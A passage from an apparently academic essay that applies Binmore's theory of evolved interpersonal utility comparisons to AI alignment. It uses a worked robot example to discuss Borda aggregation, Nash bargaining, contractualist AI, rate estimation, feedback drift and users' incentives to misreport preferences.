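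These results measure how much information training loses, but they measure it against an expected sum of users' utilities whose comparison rates Gölz and colleagues assumed. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also takes that sum as its target. Neither paper's results help a developer who doubts that the users' scales are comparable.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when people disagree, standard training with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model ranks responses by the Borda rule. This voting method scores each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. With three options, this is the same as giving 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. In the robot example, the well gets 3 points, the orchard 2 and the roof 1.

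The Borda rule in effect counts every step up anyone's ranking as equal, so the comparison rate depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the list also includes three minor variations on watering the orchard, which Adam ranks just below the original and Eve ranks level with it. The orchard now beats the well by 6.5 points to 6. This matters for chatbots because they can produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, though someone has to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

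*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that standard reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining people's interests. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies welfare economics to automatic control, discusses comparisons of people's utility more explicitly. It notes that these comparisons determine which of these rules are available, and that they enter Harsanyi's sum through the weights.

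Other researchers compare several rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents a method for building utilitarian and other social objectives into AI systems and illustrates it with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) scores its methods by utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash measures.

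Showing all three scores is useful, but the first two still require comparable utilities. The Nash measure doesn't require a comparison rate, but it does depend on where each person's zero is set. Suppose one response gives Adam 1 util and Eve 6, while another gives them 2 and 3.5. The second has the larger product, 7 against 6. If both zeros are set five utils lower, the first has the larger product, 66 against 59.5.

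### Contractualist AI

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the published proposal closest to Binmore's theory in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They cite *Natural Justice* and suggest that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational, fully informed people would reach. In their formal version, the ideal agreement is the Nash solution.

Working out this agreement often takes too much effort, so an AI would choose among simpler methods. It might simulate a negotiation, follow a stored rule, or use stored "welfare trade-off ratios", which are weights on different people's welfare and so serve as comparison rates. Levine and colleagues say it might be reasonable to weight everyone equally by default. As the robot example shows, an instruction to do this is incomplete until someone chooses the scales.

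Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules wrote little and often failed on those harder cases. Models that chose between the two methods fell in between. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method but doesn't test how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

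Their formula also makes the AI's decision about how hard to look for the Nash solution depend on the scale of Eve's utility, although the solution doesn't. The AI is supposed to choose the method with the largest expected product of gains minus a penalty for using that method. Suppose a simulated negotiation would raise the product from 8 to 12 and carry a penalty of 5, so it isn't worthwhile. If we double Eve's utils, the negotiation would raise the product from 16 to 24 and become worthwhile, though nobody's preferences have changed.

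Nobody seems to have put Binmore's evolved comparison rates into an AI system's objective, so we have to work out from his premises how that might be done. A designer could calculate the rates that evolution would eventually produce, estimate the rates that a community uses now, or let rates develop among AI agents.

### Calculating where the rates would settle

Suppose that Adam and Eve both get 0 if the robot stands idle, and that the robot can do different jobs on different days. The product of their gains is largest if the robot waters the orchard on three days in eight and draws water on the other five. Adam then gains 0.5 and Eve gains 0.625, so *U*/*V* would settle at 0.625/0.5 = 1.25.

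We had to find the Nash solution to get this rate, so the designer might as well program the robot to carry out that solution directly. In this example the rate is less useful than the solution, because at 1.25 the orchard and the well have the same weighted sum, and a robot that maximized that sum could draw water every day.

The calculation also depends on the users' bargaining power. If Adam hires a gardener and gets a utility of 0.3 even when the robot is idle, the Nash solution sends the robot to the orchard nine days in sixteen instead of six days in sixteen. Anyone who objects to evolved rates because they reflect power would have the same objection to this robot.

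### Estimating the rates that people use now

A designer could instead ask people which divisions they consider fair. The designer would measure their utilities with lotteries, then look for the comparison rate that best fits their answers. Some rate will fit almost any single judgment, so the designer would need judgments from at least two situations with different options.

In the earlier example of an invention that improved Adam's opportunities, suppose people say afterwards that 0.685 for Adam and 0.791 for Eve would be fair. They have kept the old proportions, as we would expect if they use the egalitarian rule with their old rate. If they prefer 0.866 for Adam and 0.667 for Eve, their judgment matches the new Nash solution, which the designer could have calculated without a survey.

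So an estimated rate adds information only while people's rates lag behind their options. A shared AI can create such a lag by changing what its users can do for each other, and if developers keep expanding what it can do, rates may always lag. But the estimated rate would reflect how people shared under earlier conditions, and a designer would still need a reason to think those conditions were a good guide.

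The data that developers already collect would help only a little. When people choose between two chatbot responses, they mostly reveal which one they like, but Binmore's theory requires their empathetic preferences. Judgments about who should get a kidney are closer to what the theory requires, because the judge is comparing other people. But a judge's choice of one patient only sets a limit on the comparison rate, and only if we know how many utils each patient would gain from the kidney.

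Each person surveyed would also have to make more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences, if those preferences have a simple enough structure.

### Letting rates develop among AI agents

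If each user had an AI agent, the agents could bargain repeatedly and copy whatever worked. Comparison rates might then evolve among them as Binmore thinks they do among people. His condition that bargainers know each other's empathetic preferences might be easier for agents to meet, because designers could build them to disclose their preferences.

However, the result would depend on what counts as working. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares learning agents in several simulated games. In one, called Clean Up, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. When the experimenters chose the learning method with the largest total harvest, the agents collected 1,405 apples, but one agent collected far more than the others and another far fewer. When they chose the method with the highest Nash welfare, the agents collected 1,353 apples and shared them much more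 evenly. Nash welfare was 65 in the first case and 270 in the second.

The harvests were almost the same size, so the choice of criterion mainly affected who got the apples. In another game, however, selecting on Nash welfare made the agents equal by reducing their production to the level of a standard learning algorithm.

Both criteria compare the agents' rewards directly, because an apple counts the same whoever picks it. In Binmore's account, onlookers judge success by the comparison rate they already hold. A designer reproducing this would have to give the agents a starting rate, and the population might not move far from it. The population also might not settle on a single way of sharing, as with Skyrms's greedy and modest cake-eaters.

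The agents' bargaining positions could also differ from those of the people they represent. If Adam can afford an agent that negotiates all night while Eve's must stop after ten minutes, his agent can be more patient, and the comparison rate could come to reflect Adam's and Eve's computing budgets.

### Several cultures and unfamiliar options

Binmore expects people to share a comparison rate because they grew up copying one another. Users of the same AI may live on different continents and never meet, so his theory gives no reason to expect their rates to agree. Suppose Adam comes from a society that would set *U*/*V* at 1.5 and Eve from one that would set it at 1. A robot that maximizes the weighted sum will water the orchard if it uses his society's rate and go to the well if it uses hers.

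Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving people different systems. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* reports that dividing users into groups with similar preferences tends to produce higher social welfare than fitting one reward model to everyone. This works when each group can have its own robot, but not when one action affects more than one group, as when groups share a water supply.

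Alternatively, the AI could simulate bargaining behind Binmore's thin veil, with each user keeping their own weights. This would produce a compromise between the users' rates, but it would also give them an incentive to exaggerate their weights.

Unfamiliar options raise a different problem. People might make up for the lack of a precedent by carrying over an old rate, but Binmore expects rates to differ between contexts, so they would have to choose which rate to carry over. Suppose a household uses a rate of 1 for chores and 1.5 for food. Drawing water from a well could count as either, and in the robot example this classification determines which job gets done.

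For services with no obvious human counterpart, such as an AI that negotiates on the whole family's behalf, there may be no rate to carry over. When a new situation involves many parties and a definite agreement is necessary, Levine and colleagues recommend that the people affected actually bargain. This seems sensible, especially when the stakes are high, but then the users settle the comparison themselves and the AI doesn't need an evolved rate.

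### Discrimination and feedback

Suppose a community gives men's utils twice the weight of women's, and an AI learns to do the same. If it maximizes the weighted sum, it will favor men. Equalizing the weights to correct this could make women worse off under the egalitarian rule, as it did the slave whose master kept his power. Developers would therefore have to decide which starting points and comparison rates are acceptable.

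They could refuse to use rates outside some range, but they would have to choose that range by their own moral judgment. That may well be the right thing to do, but evolution would then no longer fully determine how the AI weighs people.

Halpern and colleagues explain that stronger optimization concentrates a model's behavior on whatever the reward model favors, which can amplify majority views and biases in the data. For example, suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At one strength of optimization, the trained model gives the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time. At five times that strength, it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

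An AI might also change the culture it learns from. If children pick up comparison rates from the sharing they see around them, and an AI decides much of that sharing, they will learn the rates partly from the AI.

A simple calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that each year bargaining moves a community's *U*/*V* 5 percent of the way toward 1.2, while copying the AI moves it 30 percent of the way toward the AI's rate. Every year the developers measure the community's rate and update the AI, but their method always overestimates the rate by 0.02.

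At first the robot uses a rate of 1.22 and goes to the well. After six years its rate passes 1.25 and the robot switches to the orchard. The community's rate eventually settles at 1.32, so an error of 0.02 has moved it by 0.12. In general, the shift equals the error multiplied by the pull of the AI and divided by the pull of bargaining. If the AI handled so much that people no longer bargained with one another, nothing would stop the drift.

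Developers could limit this by measuring rates only in areas of life that the AI doesn't affect, or by keeping the AI's rate fixed. The first option becomes harder as people use AI for more things, and the second leaves the AI with an increasingly outdated rate.

### Why users might not tell the truth

In an empathy equilibrium, nobody gains by pretending to have different empathetic preferences. But Binmore's test for this equilibrium assumes that everyone already knows Adam's and Eve's personal preferences. An AI usually has to ask people for their personal preferences, and the equilibrium doesn't rule out false answers.

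Suppose the robot carries out the Nash solution and Adam says he gets nothing from the well, when he really values it at 0.2. The robot will then water the orchard every other day instead of three days in eight. Adam's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and Eve's falls from 0.625 to 0.5, although he has said nothing about how his utils compare with hers.

Eve could mislead a robot in a similar way if it makes each person's scores add up to 1. If she hides that she would like the roof mended, the robot assigns all of her score to the well and goes there instead of to the orchard.

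People can also gain by lying about comparison rates. The test protects against such lies only once the rate has settled for the options people actually face. An estimate of the rate is informative exactly when the rate hasn't settled, and a bargainer can then gain by misstating it slightly. One person's answer would hardly matter in a survey of a million people, but an organized group could still shift the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that ordinary reward learning can also give people reasons to misreport when preferences differ between groups or contexts.

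### Is the operator a philosopher-king?

A designer who has found a comparison rate must still choose between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. In Binmore's model, the choice depends on whether an outside power enforces the agreement. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales, a utilitarian robot goes to the well every day, giving Adam a utility of 0.2 and Eve 1. An egalitarian robot waters the orchard four days in nine, giving each of them about 0.56.

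The company or government that operates an AI controls what the system does, but in the model it counts as an enforcer only if Adam can't reopen the question after he learns that he has done badly. If either party can reset the household robot each morning, the operator isn't enforcing anything between them, and the egalitarian rule fits better. If a government uses an AI to assign hospital appointments and allows no appeal, the utilitarian rule fits better. The better rule therefore depends on who can override the system, which designers partly decide.

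An operator may also have power over the AI but not over its users. For example, it can make the robot draw water but can't make Eve share it with Adam. The operator could enforce only part of an agreement that combines the robot's work with promises from the users, and Binmore's two cases don't cover such an agreement.

Unlike Binmore's philosopher-king, an AI's operator also supplies something valuable and may want revenue or influence in return. An operator that can threaten to withdraw the service is a third party to the bargain and could side with one user against another. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore accepts coercion by a modern state "as long as someone is guarding the guardians." The same condition seems reasonable for anyone who justifies a utilitarian AI by its operator's power.
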